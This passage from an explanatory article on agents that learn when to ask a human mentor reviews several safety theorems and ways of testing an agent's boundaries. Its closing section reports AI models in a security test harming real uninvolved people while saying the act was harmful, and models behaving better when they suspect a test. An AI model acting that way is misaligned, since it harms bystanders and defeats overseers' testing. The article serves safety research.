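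This appears to be the first such guarantee for agents that never see exactly the same state twice and can make irreparable mistakes. But it may require a huge number of questions. The bound depends on how many measurements it takes to describe a situation, and leaving out constant factors it gives these figures:

| Measurements | Share of a million steps on which the agent may ask | Steps needed to bring this share down to 10% |
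|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Ten measurements would not be enough to describe a hospital corridor. The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might need to ask fewer questions. The agent also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing detector can do. The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent some data before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask the mentor about every kind of situation.

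### What the theorems would need to cover imagined cases

Answers to hypothetical queries could provide this data, but the theorems don't cover them, because in both papers the agent asks about its current situation. The mentor sees that situation directly, and the agent does what the mentor would do, so the step is no riskier than if the mentor had taken it. The answer also can't be wrong, because the theorems use the mentor's own behaviour as the standard.

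A nurse's answer about an imagined corridor may not match what she would do in a real one. Local generalization limits the risk of applying her answer to similar cases only if the two match. Suppose 1% of her answers are wrong in this way, and acting on a wrong answer leads to catastrophe 10% of the time. The risk is then 0.1% per step, and an agent that relies on a different answer at each of 1,000 steps is back to a 37% chance of survival.

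For the guarantee to still hold, designers would need to limit how often such answers are wrong, and the limit would have to be stricter the longer the agent runs. An agent that takes ten times as many steps would need a tenth of the error rate to keep the total risk about the same.

The cases the nurse pictures would also have to be close to the real ones. If the robot describes a 60 cm gap and she pictures 90 cm, her answer is about a gap 30 cm wider than the one the robot meant. A "no" to a hypothetical query also only rules out one action, whereas a mentor always shows the agent something to do. After a "no", the agent needs a safe alternative, such as stopping, or it has to ask again.

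A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask about hypothetical cases before it starts work, and to ask live questions whenever it meets a situation unlike any it has asked about. This is the same cautious default as that of Zhang's robot, which treats unknown features as locked. Live questions protect the agent where its earlier answers are least relevant, but they don't help if the nurse gave a wrong answer about a case the agent considers familiar.

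### Plan for the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to ask by weighing hypotheses about the world instead of measuring similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a huge set of world models and updates its belief in each one from what it observes. It takes the most probable models in order until they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

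Suppose the hospital robot has three models of a treatment room, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| World model | Belief | Reward for driving through | Reward for going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is empty | 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The room is crowded | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The room is sterile | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

If β is 95%, the robot considers only the first two models. Driving through earns at least 0.7 in both, so the robot drives through. If β is 99%, it has to consider the sterile room too, and it goes round.

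To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs. It asks when these models predict that the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or when its worst case is zero whatever it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, and that its chance of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

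Their main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described the event or told the agent that it is bad.

The proof uses a second world model, identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Before the event, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the second one. As long as the agent keeps considering this model, causing the event looks worthless, so the agent will do something else or ask the mentor.

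This could protect a cat that nobody put on the robot's list. If no cat has ever escaped, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably not let one out unless the mentor did so first. But after a first escape, the theorem no longer applies. Such a robot is just as reluctant to cause a harmless event that has never happened, such as a medicine delivery to a newly opened ward.

The necessary pessimism may be extreme. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

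(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true world model, and *c* is its initial belief in the second model divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, β has to be at least 99.99995% to guarantee a risk of no more than 5%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise *w* before the agent takes over. But nobody can compute this agent's decisions except with very simple sets of models.

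### Learn which actions the mentor might take

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) assumes more about the mentor and obtains a more definite result. The danger is a *trap*, a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it has at least a small probability ε of taking the best action.

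Any action that this mentor might take is therefore safe. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the mentor, and drops any that become too improbable. It acts alone only if the mentor might choose the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that its nurse sometimes drives trolleys through the treatment room and that she never does. If it sees her drive one through, it can rule out "never" and go through itself. But if she takes the best route only 1% of the time, the robot may have to let her decide about 100 times before it sees that route.

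The agent eventually does almost as well as the best possible policy, even if the mentor usually doesn't. Its questions also become rare. When the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number of questions grows only tenfold, and the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth. But the bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

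Hypothetical queries would fit this approach fairly naturally, although Kosoy's proof doesn't cover them. Suppose the robot asks the nurse whether she would ever drive through the room, and she says yes 90% of the time if she sometimes would and 5% of the time if she never would. One yes reduces the probability of "never" from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) = 5.3%. A second yes reduces it to 0.3% if the errors are independent. If the robot drops hypotheses below 1%, two answers about hypothetical cases can replace one real observation. But if she misunderstood the question both times, the robot may drop the true hypothesis.

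The approaches place their demands in different places:

| Approach | Assumption about the mentor | What the agent needs | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a learnable pattern | A perfect measure of similarity | Nearly the mentor's reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Won't cause the catastrophe | Practically unlimited computing power | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, and few unprecedented events |
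| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Nearly the best possible reward |

Kosoy's agent asks the fewest questions as its plans grow longer, but it depends on a complete list of hypotheses, and a hospital has too many possible situations to list. Plaut's agent works without such a list, so it is the closest to something a robot could use. Designers could approximate its similarity check with an imperfect detector, but they would lose the guarantee.

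### Test the agent on fresh cases

Since no theorem applies to an agent that learned from hypothetical cases, designers have to test it before they rely on it. They can test it as they tested the nurse, with cases whose verdicts are known. The cases have to be new, because the agent may have memorized the ones it learned from.

In the treatment-room example, asking the nurse was worthwhile only if her false permission rate was below 3.9%. If the agent's learned boundary replaces her answers, designers can hold it to the same limit. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3.9%, the agent has to judge 76 prohibited cases in a row without a false permission (0.961⁷⁶ is just under 0.05). This is the same calculation that gave 299 cases for a limit of 1%.

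A fairly good agent may fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only 47% of the time (0.99⁷⁶ ≈ 0.47). Designers who want to allow one mistake can use 120 cases instead, but they must decide this beforehand. If they wait for a failure and then add more cases, the agent gets an extra chance and the stated confidence is too high. Correcting the agent and repeating the same 76 cases is worse, since those cases are no longer fresh.

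The test also needs permitted cases, since an agent that forbids everything would pass all 76 prohibited ones.

The result applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose all 76 come from day shifts, but 10% of the prohibited cases the robot will meet happen at night. If the robot makes no mistakes by day but allows half of the prohibited acts at night, it will pass the test. Its actual false permission rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, which is over the limit. Testing it on a random sample of the situations it will face would avoid this problem, but designers may not know what those are until the robot is at work.

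Even when the result is valid, the risk still compounds across cases. An agent that allows just under 3.9% of prohibited cases has about a 55% chance of allowing at least one if it meets 20 independent ones.

### A driver's test for robots

A test can be much shorter if the designers know how the agent makes decisions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a small set of questions that shows whether a robot's behaviour is best by a person's standards. They assume that the robot always maximizes some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the person also uses.

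Suppose the only features are minutes of delay and close passes to patients. The nurse considers a close pass as bad as a 20-minute delay, and the longest detour in the hospital takes 12 minutes. Designers could ask the robot to choose between these options:

| Choice | Correct answer | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute detour or a 12-minute detour | 5 minutes | Delay counts against a route |
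| A 5-minute detour or a close pass | 5 minutes | A close pass is worse than a 5-minute delay |
| A 12-minute detour or a close pass | 12 minutes | A close pass is worse than a 12-minute delay |

The second question is redundant because a robot that takes a 12-minute detour to avoid a close pass will also take a 5-minute one. The other two questions are enough to check every choice between a detour and a close pass in this hospital.

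In general, let **w** be the robot's weights, let *a* be a best action by the person's standards in some state, and let *b* be a worse one. The test requires

**w** · (features expected after *a* − features expected after *b*) > 0

for every such pair in every state. If all these conditions hold, any policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person. A computer can then remove the conditions that follow from the others. The difference has to be greater than zero because a robot that is indifferent might choose correctly in the test and wrongly later.

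In one grid world, where a robot had to reach a goal without stepping in water, the test needed only two questions. In a driving simulation, the researchers turned 100 comparisons from a simulated person into a test, and one version classified every robot correctly with six questions. In a small pilot study, a test built from real people's comparisons was 72% accurate, so errors in the answers about what people want also weaken the test.

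Designers have to ask about the robot's rewards or about which course of events it prefers. If they can only ask which action it would take, no test can completely rule out a false pass, because the robot might choose differently the next time it is in the same state.

A weighted sum also treats a prohibition as a penalty, which a long enough detour can outweigh. If the hospital opens a new wing where avoiding a close pass means a 40-minute detour, a robot that passed the test may choose the close pass. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built test environments can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester needs to see the robot's entire policy in both. This would check the robot against the nurse's trade-offs more thoroughly, but the robot would still treat the prohibition as a penalty.

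### Knowing a boundary and respecting it

This kind of test works only if the preferences an agent states also determine what it does. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, which guarantees this, but agents built on language models can violate that assumption.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) investigated an incident in which AI models taking a security test acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They let a model continue its task and separately asked it about the act. The model often said that the act would harm real people, yet did it when it continued the task. Giving the model more information about who would be affected improved its answers but not its behaviour. Most of the other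 models they tested showed a similar gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They lacked the information about training needed to check this, and they studied only security tasks. But their suggestion fits Pochampally's finding that models stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a description of it.

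When an agent learns from hypothetical queries, a correct answer about the boundary isn't evidence that the agent will stay within it. Designers should therefore build the 76 prohibited cases into real tasks, with harmless substitutes for anything the agent could damage, and count how often it crosses the boundary. The tasks should also be long and hard enough that crossing the boundary would help the agent finish.

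Even then, an agent may behave better because it recognizes the test. Some of the newer models in the investigation behaved better than the older ones, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, we can't tell from its 76 correct decisions how often it will break the rule at work. AISI concludes that test environments have to prevent harm even when the models inside them don't behave as expected.
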